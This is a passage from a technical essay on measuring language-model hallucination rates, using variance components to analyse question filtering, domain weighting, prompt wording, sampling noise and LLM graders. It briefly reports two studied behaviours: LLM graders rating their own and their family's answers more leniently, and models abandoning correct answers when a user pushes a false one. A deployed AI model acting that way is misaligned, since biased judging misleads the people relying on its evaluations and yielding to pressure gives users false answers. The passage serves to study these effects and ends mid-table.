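The FACTS search task relies more heavily on questions that Gemini failed. People wrote 328 of its 1,884 questions and checked that Gemini 1.5 could not answer them even with search. Another 268 are questions that a Gemini model failed with standard search tools. Together these make up nearly a third of the task. Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest search score, so selecting questions that older models failed need not prevent a newer model from the same family from ranking first.

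Zhan and colleagues selected queries that produced hallucinations rather than wrong answers. For their test of research agents, they ran two open-source agents on a pool of queries and kept the 75 with the highest average hallucination scores. They used two agents to avoid picking queries that were hard for only one, and then tested six other agents. The resulting rates are useful for comparing agents on queries likely to cause hallucinations, but they overstate how often the agents hallucinate on ordinary queries.

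The model that writes the questions can also affect scores. GPT-5 wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit models from the same family.

### What filtering does to the components

A difficulty filter raises the rate of false answers and makes the remaining questions more alike. Suppose the share of models that answer a question falsely is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. The variance between questions is then 100²/12, or about 833 squared percentage points. If the evaluator keeps only the harder half, the shares run from 50 to 100%. The average rate of false answers rises from 50% to 75%, and the variance falls to 50²/12, or about 208. An evaluator who uses variance components from a filtered benchmark to plan a test of ordinary questions could therefore badly underestimate how many questions the test needs.

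A benchmark can show how difficulty affects results by making it part of the design. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 prompts that often lead models to make factual errors, sorted into easy, moderate and hard. The models' factual precision fell from the easy prompts to the hard ones. Separate results for each level show whether two models differ throughout or only on hard prompts.

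The same approach works for rare and common facts. Suppose a model gives false answers to 5% of questions about well-known subjects and 40% of questions about obscure ones. If nine in ten of its users' questions are about well-known subjects, 8.5% of its answers to users will be false. A benchmark that contains only obscure subjects would give a rate of 40%. Both figures can be correct, but only the first estimates how often users will get false answers.

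### Questions that everyone gets right

A saturated question, one that every model answers correctly, reveals no differences between models. Suppose two models give false answers to 20% and 30% of 100 questions. Adding 100 saturated questions halves these rates to 10% and 15%. The gap between the models and its standard error also halve, so the ranking is no more dependable even though the test is twice as long.

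Whether a question is saturated depends on which models are tested. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a physics benchmark, CritPt v2, with 70 problems. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so the company uses only the other 40 in its overall index. Those 30 problems could still distinguish between weaker models.

Removing the 30 problems can also change how strong models rank. Suppose one of the seven models solves all 30 of them and 20 of the remaining 40, while a newer model solves 25 of the 30 and 22 of the 40. The older model leads 71% to 67% on the full set but trails 50% to 55% on the hard subset. Both rankings are valid, but the first compares the models on all 70 problems and the second only on the hard ones.

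At least one model's net score rose when Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience. On the original questions, Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67% in September 2026. On the new edition, the same model has a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%. Removing questions that a model nearly always gets right can't raise its accuracy, so something else must have. The company also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the grader, and any of these could be the reason. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

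At the other extreme, a question that no model answers correctly can't separate models by accuracy, but it can be very informative about hallucination, because some models will decline to answer and others will make something up. Zhan and colleagues included 25 such queries, which they made by changing a condition, such as a date, in answerable queries so that no answer existed. An evaluator who selects questions only for how well they separate models by accuracy would discard such questions.

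### When is a domain fixed?

A hospital that will use a model only for medical questions should treat the domain as fixed, because any unusual strength in medicine is part of what the hospital wants to measure. Someone who claims that one model is generally more factually reliable than another should treat domains as random and count that strength as error, because the claim also covers domains outside the test.

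With $n_d$ random domains and $n_q$ questions in each, the generalizability coefficient is

$$
E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{md}/n_d+\sigma^2_{mq:d,e}/(n_d n_q)}
$$

The second term in the denominator is the interaction between model and domain. The third contains the interaction between model and question, and noise. If the domains are fixed, the second term also goes into the numerator, because it then counts as a real difference between models.

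Suppose the three components are 40, 30 and 1,500 squared percentage points, and the evaluator has 100 questions per domain.

| Claim | Test | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in health | 100 health questions | 0.82 |
| Reliability in general | 100 health questions | 0.47 |
| Reliability in general | 600 questions in six domains | 0.84 |
| Reliability in these six domains | 600 questions in six domains | 0.95 |

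The same 100 health questions measure a model's reliability on health fairly well but its general reliability poorly. Adding more domains would help, but adding more health questions would not solve the problem, since even 10,000 of them would raise the coefficient for general reliability only from 0.47 to 0.57.

Treating domains as random also assumes that the tested domains resemble the rest. That assumption is doubtful for the six domains in AA-Omniscience, because Jackson and colleagues chose them for their economic importance and for how much people use language models in them. A claim about reliability in those six domains is easier to defend than one about reliability in general.

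### How much should each domain count?

An overall rate is a weighted average of the domain rates, so the choice of weights can change which model looks better. Suppose two models answer 100 questions in each of two domains.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, health | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Model A, law | 20 | 56 | 24 |
| Model B, health | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Model B, law | 80 | 15 | 5 |

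With equal weights, A gives false answers to 30% of questions and B to 17.5%. For a clinic where 90% of questions are about health, the rates are 9% for A and 19.5% for B. A is the better choice only if health makes up more than about 72% of the questions. The weights should come from the expected use, such as a log of users' questions. A benchmark that pools all its questions gives the most weight to the domain with the most questions, and that domain may be the largest only because its developers could easily find material for it.

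Choosing weights is harder when the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions a model didn't answer correctly, as in AA-Omniscience. Model A has a lower rate than B in both health (20% vs. 25%) and law (70% vs. 75%). Yet A's pooled rate is 60% and B's is 35%, because pooling in effect weights the domains differently for each model. Most of the questions A fails to answer correctly are about law, where both models have high rates, while most of B's are about health.

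An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the rate in each domain, then averaging the domain rates with the same weights for every model. With equal weights, A's rate is 45% and B's is 50%. This average no longer equals a model's total false answers divided by the total number of questions it failed to answer correctly, so the evaluator should publish the domain rates and weights too.

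## How much comes from the wording of the prompt?

Even with the format and questions fixed, an evaluator can word the prompt in many equally good ways. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" ask for the same fact. Rewording a whole test often changes many of a model's individual answers but moves its average score by only a point or two, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

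*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports results for a small model on ARC-Easy, a school science test. After the researchers rephrased the answer options, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. These figures imply about 2,500 questions, so about one answer in ten changed between right and wrong.

These counts are enough to estimate two variance components. Let d be the difference between a question's scores in the two wordings, which is −1, 0 or 1. Then

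$$
\hat\sigma^2_{wq,e}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{2}=\frac{0.101}{2}=0.051 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_w=\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{wq,e}}{n_q}=0.00018-0.00002=0.00016
$$

The interaction between wording and question, including any noise, has a variance of about 500 squared percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the main effect of wording. Two wordings are far too few to estimate the main effect well, but the difference between the two variances is large.

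An average over $n_q$ questions in a single wording has an error variance of σ²_w + σ²_wq,e/$n_q$ from these two sources. A longer test averages out the interaction (σ²_wq,e) but not the main effect (σ²_w), so the standard error falls from 2.6 points with 100 questions to only 1.3 with 2,500. The interaction matters far more to someone who asks a model one question, because nothing is averaged.

Similar results come from tests in which models write their own answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 9.1% with the original wording and 7.1% on average over all wordings, yet 40% of the questions were marked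 right under some wordings and wrong under others.

Those marks were correct, incorrect and not attempted, which makes the result more relevant to hallucination than accuracy alone would be. For 21.8% of the questions, GPT-3.5's mark on the original wording differed from its most common mark. Only 9.1% of the questions were marked correct on the original wording, and only 6.8% had "correct" as their most common mark, so at most 15.9% can have moved into or out of "correct". On at least 5.9% of the questions, then, the change was between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which affects the hallucination rate over all questions but not accuracy.

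### Prompt multiplicity

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this pattern prompt multiplicity: different prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They measure it in two ways. **Ambiguity** is the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead the model to different options:

$$
\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\;\mathbb{1}\left[G(p^i(x_k))\neq G(p^j(x_k))\right]
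$$

Here G(pⁱ(xₖ)) is the option that model G chooses for question k under prompt i. The **self-consistency** of a question is the probability that the model chooses the same option under two randomly chosen prompts. If a model picks A under 18 prompts and B under two, the question counts as ambiguous, but its self-consistency is still about 0.8.

The experiments covered 16 models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers took the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, so the choice involved no randomness. The table gives the range across models for six of the benchmarks.

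| Benchmark | What differed between prompts | Prompts | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | order of six worked examples | 50 | 0.7–1.3 | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | phrasing | 10 | 0.8–1.5 | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | order of the answer options | 20 | 0.2–1.4 | 31–70% |
| CommonsenseQA | choice of 16 worked examples | 50 | 0.5–1.2 | 32–95% |
| FEVER | choice of 16 worked examples | 50 | 0.1–11.9 | 1–99% |
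| TrueFalse | choice of 16 worked examples | 50 | 0.8–9.4 | 13–100% |

The other two, HotpotQA and TriviaQA-Indic, showed similar trends.

The clearest case is Med-HALT, a medical benchmark on which rewording the prompt changed many answers but barely changed accuracy. Across the 16 models, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.6 points, while ambiguity, the share of questions whose answer changed, averaged 53%. Llama2-13B answered 37.6% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but changed its answer to 58% of them.

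Only the Wiki-FACTOR prompts were reworded. The Med-HALT prompts varied only in the order of the answer options, so the main result is about option order. A paraphrasing model reworded the Wiki-FACTOR prompts, and nobody checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

Ambiguity also rises with the number of prompts, because one differing answer is enough to make a question count as ambiguous. Suppose a model gives a second answer to a question for 5% of prompts. The question will count as ambiguous 40% of the time with 10 prompts, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. The benchmarks in the table therefore can't be ranked by ambiguity, but self-consistency doesn't have this problem.

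On FEVER and TrueFalse, where the model judges whether statements are true, the choice of worked examples also changed some models' average accuracy a lot. Several weak models scored about 50% on TrueFalse with an ambiguity of 100%. A model would get that result if it answered "true" to every statement after one set of examples and "false" to every statement after another.

### Persistent and random errors

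Ganesh and colleagues use self-consistency to separate two kinds of hallucination. They call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and they count a wrong answer to such a question as a persistent error. A question with two competing answers reaches this threshold only if the more common answer appears under about 89% of prompts. They class everything below the threshold as randomness, even if the benchmark's default prompt happens to produce the right answer.

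Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, as expected of a benchmark about popular misconceptions. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT were far more random. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, the same model answered 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the order of the options.

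The name "random" is slightly misleading, because a given prompt always produced the same answer in these experiments. In generalizability theory, persistent errors count as variation between questions, and random errors count mostly as interaction between wording and question. Averaging over many wordings gives a better estimate of the hallucination rate but does not remove persistent errors.

The distinction also matters for detecting hallucinations. Ganesh and colleagues tested four scores that people use to flag them, such as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. These scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. A check based on these scores can therefore easily miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

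A persistent error doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified questions that three models consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then found other harmless prompts under which the models gave wrong answers with high certainty (*HACK*). These confident errors were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations. An error can therefore persist across every wording in a test and still disappear under one the evaluator didn't try.

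When a model has a search tool, the wording of the prompt can also affect what it retrieves. When Ganesh and colleagues added retrieved Wikipedia passages, consistent correct answers became more common, but some persistent errors became random, often because of what the search returned. For one item about a bar owner, only some paraphrases retrieved the document with the correct retirement year. The model corrected its answer when it had that document and otherwise repeated its old one, so self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

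The choice of models is a serious limitation. They have between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters, and the newest are from the 2024 Llama 3 family. One of these, Llama3-8B-Instruct, had the lowest ambiguity on Med-HALT, at 31%. The share of answers that change, over half in this study, may well be lower for better models.

### Wording against repeated sampling

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer after rewording isn't necessarily due to the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a study with one sample per prompt can't separate this variation from the effect of prompts, and may overestimate that effect.

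*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) best separates the effect of wording from chance variation on factual questions. It tested four models on 150 questions from SimpleQA, 102 from TruthfulQA and 150 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that allows some chance in the choice of words. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

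On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the same prompt was sampled repeatedly and 17.2% of the time when the wording changed. Halving a disagreement rate gives a variance, so noise contributes 0.033, and wording and noise together contribute 0.086. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.053 for wording alone. If the model gets about half the questions right, as it did in the July study, a single answer has a variance of 0.25, which divides as follows.

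| Source, for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA | Variance, in squared points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1,640 | 66% |
| Wording, within a question | 530 | 21% |
| Repeated samples | 330 | 13% |

The choice of question still causes the most variation, but for this model, rewording a question adds more variation than repeating it verbatim. Because the paraphrases are nested in questions, the wording row combines the main effect of wording with its interaction with the question.

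Faulty paraphrases probably don't explain most of the 10.6-point gap. Two language models and a separate entailment test, which checks whether each version implies the other, screened the paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the screening on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs they checked. If 2% of the paraphrases changed the meaning, about 4% of pairs would include a faulty one. Even if every such pair produced a disagreement, that would account for less than half of the gap.

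Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts at a question using one wording with five attempts using different wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Testing a model by repeating one prompt therefore overstates how dependable it will be for users who phrase things in their own ways.

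Results vary from run to run even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most probable next word. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on 6,596 versions of the GSM8K questions with identical settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed. They attribute this to the software and hardware that run the models. About as many results changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed.

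Averaging over a large benchmark nearly always hides this noise. Even the higher noise of Qwen-3 8B at a temperature of 0.7 would add only about 0.2 points to the standard error of an average over 6,000 questions. This is consistent with the stable scores Jackson and colleagues found when they repeated AA-Omniscience ten times. However, a stable average is very weak evidence that a user who asks a question again will get the same answer.

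Reruns made close together can miss variation that appears later. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, made 276 requests three times each, and each request produced the same output all three times. But in one condition, Llama 3.2 3B gave 7 correct answers out of 46 in an earlier period and 16 out of 46 in a later one. The researchers had also corrected details of the procedure, so time is only one possible cause. An evaluator who wants the conclusion to hold next month should spread some of the reruns over several weeks.

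Changes to the decoding settings are distinct from noise. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) tried 37 variations of the random seed and sampling settings in *PROOF*, and accuracy moved by up to 15.7 points. Evaluators should keep the settings fixed within a comparison and publish them with the rate.

### When rewording changes the average

PROOF also shows that the main effect of wording isn't always small. The benchmark has 18,486 multiple-choice questions, each with a base version, six other neutral versions and two that push a wrong answer. Every question includes "I don't know" as an option. An instruction to be concise lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised Granite-3.3-8B's by 14.8.

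These are the extremes among 108 combinations of model and neutral version, so they don't describe a typical change. They do show a strong interaction between model and wording. Adding questions doesn't reduce this interaction, which can change a ranking. Qwen2.5-14B was 14 points ahead of Granite-3.3-8B before the instruction was added and about 27 points behind afterwards.

Some kinds of rewording cause more errors than others across models. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) applied 32 kinds of change to mathematics problems and MMLU questions. Adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 27.9% for retelling the problem as a story and 48.9% for breaking it into a series of smaller questions. The most damaging changes were largely the same across the eight models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Each model answered each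 version only once, so all these figures include run-to-run noise.

The study tested about 20 versions of each problem. GPT-OSS-20B got 81.2% of the MMLU questions right in the original wording, 97.0% in at least one version and 23.4% in all of them. Much of that range comes from the number of versions, since each one is another chance for the answer to change. In a separate calculation, the result changed for 67% of problems under at least one version in the full set. With one version chosen at random, it changed for 30% of those problems, or about 20% of all problems.

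Thakur and colleagues also conclude that better models depend more on the wording of the prompt, because strong models lost more correct answers than they gained. This is partly arithmetic, since a model with 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 percentage points but can lose up to 95. In their definitions, losses minus gains equals twice the original accuracy minus the sum of the best and worst results, so a strong correlation with original accuracy is unsurprising.

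It is fairer to compare how many questions have answers that depend on wording at all. Faghih and colleagues report this for up to 21 models, each tested on the same set of wordings. The table gives medians.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Questions right in some wordings and wrong in others |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 23.6% |
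| GSM8K | 93.8% | 19.7% |

The share due to wording is largest where models get about half the questions right, and smaller where they get nearly all or nearly none. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and the newest models they did test include GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen 3.8 27B. Going by this pattern, a stronger model's answers will probably change less with wording on easy tests. But wording could still decide many of its answers on a benchmark that its developers filtered until good models got about half the questions right.

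### Which wordings are admissible?

All of these figures depend on what counts as another wording of the same prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls this "a substantive decision, not a technical one", and Messing's analysis of MMLU shows how large its effect can be.

Messing wrote five wordings of the prompt. Four of them gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all the prompt terms together contributed 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so models replied at greater length and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. If the other components stayed the same, the prompt variance would have grown more than eightyfold.

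Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the answer format. That was the right decision for a study of wording. The 70% is still useful to know, but it measures the effect of not requesting the format that the scoring program needs.

Individual answers could still have changed with the wording, because the 2.7% is a share of the variance of an average over 200 questions and four wordings. That averaging divides the variance from the interaction between wording and question by 800. The prompt terms also exclude any effect of a wording on only one model's answers to particular questions, because Messing's analysis leaves interactions among three conditions in the remainder.

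The same prompt can amount to a different task for different models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Claude 3 answered in full sentences when the standard prompt called for a single letter, so the evaluators added "Answer with only a single letter" to the prompt for Claude 3. Adding this instruction for every model would have kept the comparison cleaner.

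Instructions about length or declining need more care in a hallucination study than in a test of accuracy, because they change what the model is supposed to do:

- **Being brief.** A shorter answer contains fewer claims, so it is less likely to include a false one even if the model is no more accurate.
- **Declining when unsure.** Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Told to decline when unsure, it declines 25, of which it would have got 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate over all questions falls from 30% to 10%.

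An average over prompts with and without such an instruction describes neither situation, so each version needs its own rate. Chetvergov and colleagues count both the concise version and one with explicit advice about abstaining as neutral wordings. Some of the change in accuracy under the concise instruction may come from models choosing "I don't know" more or less often. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B chose it so often that it scored below chance even with the base prompt.

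By the same standard, several of the changes in *The Wording Effect* are doubtful. Only a language model checked that the correct answers stayed the same. A change can also make a task harder without changing its answer. When the researchers expanded a problem about the thickness of four books into a list of questions, the model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Rewriting a problem as a program, removing content and adding ambiguity also go beyond what most users would call asking the same thing.

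Pressure from the user belongs in a separate test too, because a message that asserts something false adds information to the prompt, and the result measures resistance to persuasion. Dutta and colleagues wrote 12 messages that contradict a model's correct answer and push a false one. The share of correct answers that a model abandoned for the false one had a standard deviation of 8 to 13 percentage points across messages. Each model had only 23 to 37 suitable questions, so part of that spread could come from which messages happened to work on which questions.

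Excluding too many wordings can also understate the variation. Faghih and colleagues accepted only paraphrases that passed strict checks of meaning, and they describe the variation they found as a lower bound on what real users would produce. A useful set of wordings would start with questions as people actually phrase them, including typing errors and clumsy sentences, and drop only those that ask for something else.

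## How much comes from the grader?

Different graders can give the same answers very different hallucination rates. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five language models graded 200 answers from each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, acting as a dental hygiene coach. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in 39% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 21.5% of Granite-4.1-8B's. Another grader, Granite-4.2-30B, flagged them in only 3.5% of the same Granite-4.1-8B answers.

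All five graders flagged Qwen more often than the other model, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's marks show a clear difference between the two. Its gap was 17.5 points. The other four graders had gaps of 1 to 3.5 points, with confidence intervals that included zero.

### Severity and unequal treatment

A strict grader raises every model's rate. Educational measurement calls this severity, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that score essays. In a G-study, severity is the main effect of the grader, and it changes the models' rates but not their ranking. If a grader is harder on some models than on others, there is an interaction between model and grader, which can change the ranking.

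Two graders that differ only in severity can have very different error rates. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the grader pplx wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound answers and missed 31.5% of hallucinations, while GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%. Suppose each grader's error rates are the same for two models that actually hallucinate in 10% and 30% of their answers.

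| | True rate | Rate from pplx | Rate from GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Model B | 30% | 23% | 48% |
| Gap | 20 points | 13 points | 13 points |

The graders disagree by about 26 points on each model's rate, yet they give the same ranking and the same gap.

A severe grader can also appear to treat models unequally. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged Qwen's dental answers 1.8 times as often as Granite's. At the same ratio, Granite-4.2-30B, which flagged 3.5% of Granite's answers, would have flagged 6.3% of Qwen's, a gap of only 2.8 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's wide gap may therefore mean only that it flags more answers of every kind. The study had no verified labels to check whether the extra flags were correct. At least one other grader confirmed 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, compared with 80–96% of the other graders' flags.

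### A ceiling that more questions can't raise

Unequal treatment limits how dependable a ranking can be. For a test in one format, with $n_q$ questions, $n_g$ graders and $n_r$ gradings of each answer, the error that affects comparisons between models is

$$
\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{mq}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mg}}{n_g}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mqg}}{n_q n_g}+\frac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_q n_g n_r}
$$

Every term except the second has the number of questions in its denominator. With one grader and an unlimited number of questions, only the interaction between model and grader remains:

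$$
E\rho^2\;\to\;\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mg}}
$$

Suppose the model component is 40, the model × grader component is 10, and the other components add up to 1,000 for a single question. With one grader, Eρ² is 0.67 for 100 questions and 0.78 for 1,000, and it can't exceed 0.80 however many questions are added. A second grader would raise that limit to 0.89.

The algebra is standard, but Anand measured the ceiling on real question sets. Nine graders each scored the answers of 42 systems three times on a scale from 0 to 5, giving about 350,000 judgments in total. Three of the question sets came from established benchmarks of general answer quality. Anand built the fourth by choosing the questions on which systems differed most.

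| Question set | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The nine graders include the weak and outdated ones that Anand added as a test, so the six-grader column is the better guide to practice. According to that column, a single grader can give a dependable ranking on three of the four sets. Anand concludes that one current grader can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of questions. This conclusion is too firm, because the ceiling of 0.798 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87.

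The ceiling also depends on what the scores are meant to distinguish. For MT-Bench, the nine-grader ceiling drops from 0.600 to 0.404 when the scores are used to compare models rather than combinations of model and prompt set-up.

Better instructions can raise the ceiling without adding graders. Anand regraded MT-Bench with its own template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the systems, questions and graders common to both versions. Anand changed all three at once, so the reference answers may explain only part of the improvement.

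Asking graders which of two answers is better raised the ceiling further. In a smaller experiment, four graders compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions. The ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1), or 0.954–0.974 without the oldest models. Anand argues that even the lower ends of these intervals exceed every ceiling from separate scoring, but that holds only for the nine-grader panel. The six current graders reached 0.929 on one set, so the advantage of comparison over separate scoring is less certain when the panel is good and the questions are well chosen.

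In pairwise comparison, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Evaluators can balance this effect by running every comparison in both orders. A buyer can use win rates against a baseline to rank models, but not to find a model's hallucination rate, the share of its answers that are false.

### Graders of safety and general quality

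Messing found that graders were the largest source of variation in data from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Three graders judged 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the grading prompt.

| Source | Share of the variance of the estimated average |
|---|---|
| Grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
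| Response × grader | 16.7% |
| Wording of the grading prompt × grader | 12.4% |
| Wording of the grading prompt | under 0.5% |

The three grader terms add up to 73%. The wording hardly mattered on average, but it moved different graders in different directions.

These shares are for an average over 141 responses. Averaging shrinks the response × grader term but not the grader's severity. For a single response, the response × grader component is dozens of times larger than the severity component. Severity therefore matters most when estimating the overall safety rate, but disagreement over a particular response matters more when judging whether that response is safe.

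Messing's analysis has no model × grader term. Each response comes from one model, so any variance from graders treating models unequally falls into the response × grader term. The 43.8% shows that a different panel could report a quite different safety rate, but not that it would rank the four models differently.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) found that the effect of a grading prompt depended heavily on the grader. The study compared nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or translating the instructions into the language of the text, and collected over a million scores from four graders in 27 languages.

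| Share of the variance of single scores | Grader | Strategy | Grader × strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 8.7% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Summarization | 43.8% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Question answering | 25.1% | 5.9% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics | 22.2% | 3.6% | 29.7% |
| Translation | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Translating the instructions raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32, on identical texts. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on one grader can't assume it will work on another. Part of the interaction between grader and prompt arises because Gemma 3 gave unusually low scores with the plainest prompt and ordinary ones with the rest.

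The 43.8% for summarization matches Messing's figure only by coincidence, because one is a share of the variation in single scores and the other a share of the variation in an average. The summarization figure is also high largely because of the texts. The summaries were all reference texts written by people, so they probably differed little in quality, and the graders accounted for more of the variation. The translation task included a large set of machine translations of uneven quality, about a third of all the texts in the study. Without that set, the grader's share for translation rises from 0.6% to 4.8%. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't compare tested models in this analysis, so it can't show whether graders would rank models differently.

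Anand, Messing, and Mehrabi and colleagues all studied general quality or safety. Whether a document supports a claim is a narrower question than how good an answer is, so graders of factuality could well agree more with each other. The shares of variance due to factuality graders therefore need separate estimates.

### Three graders in FACTS Grounding

The first version of the FACTS document task gives an estimate of how much the grader matters. Jacovi and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the long answers of nine models to 1,719 requests. The hallucination rate, which is the share of all answers marked inaccurate before evasive ones were removed, averaged 16% across the nine models with Gemini as the grader, 23% with Claude and 32% with GPT-4o.

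Jacovi and colleagues don't split the variance, but their table of nine models and three graders is complete, so the mean-square method applies. Averaging their public and private question sets gives these components, in squared percentage points:

$$
\hat\sigma^2_m=82.1 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_g=61.5 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{mg,e}=6.3
$$

Models account for 55% of the variance, graders for 41% and the remainder for 4%. One grader is enough to rank these models (Eρ² = 0.93) but gives a poor estimate of each model's rate (Φ = 0.55), with a standard error of about 8 points. Averaging all three graders raises Φ to 0.78 and reduces the standard error to about 5 points.

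Eρ² is high in large part because the weakest models scored more than 20 points below the best. Among the top five, the model component falls to 5.0 and the remainder to 4.0, so Eρ² for one grader is 0.55. Adding questions could remove at most about a fifth of that remainder. This estimate is very rough because it uses only five models, but it suggests that a single grader is much less dependable for choosing between good models.

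Jacovi and colleagues used a panel partly because models tend to rate their own answers higher, by 3.23% on average in their data. A good model deserves high marks from every grader, so self-preference has to be measured against the other graders' scores. GPT-4o scored its own answers 9.0 points below the average of the other two graders, but it scored the other eight models' answers 13.0 points below, so it graded itself about 4 points more leniently. The same calculation gives 3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

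The evidence that graders favor their whole family is weaker. In percentage points, only Claude was more lenient with its own family, by 3 points, while the other two were slightly harsher with theirs. But scores close to 100% leave little room for leniency. In log-odds, all three graders favored their own families, by 0.04 to 0.21, and the largest difference would add about 3 points to a score of 80%. In Anand's study, preference for a grader's own answers explained only 0.8–4.8% of the variance between systems and graders, so most unequal treatment must have other causes.

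### How accurate are graders of factuality?

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, so evaluators compare their marks with human labels. Accuracy is misleading when most answers are sound, because a grader that never flags anything will usually be right. Many studies therefore report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for sound and faulty answers. The F1 score for each class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the grader's marks for that class that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases in that class that the grader finds).

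For answers about images, the FACTS grader had a macro F1 of 78.2 for detecting contradictions and 72.3 for judging whether the answer covered the essential facts. Cheng and colleagues also report that 63% of the contradictions it flagged matched the human labels, and that it found 78% of the contradictions the annotators had marked.

Agreement was lower on long answers based on documents. The published percentages for the two current FACTS graders imply the following counts for 320 test answers, 68 of which human annotators marked as unsupported.

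| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
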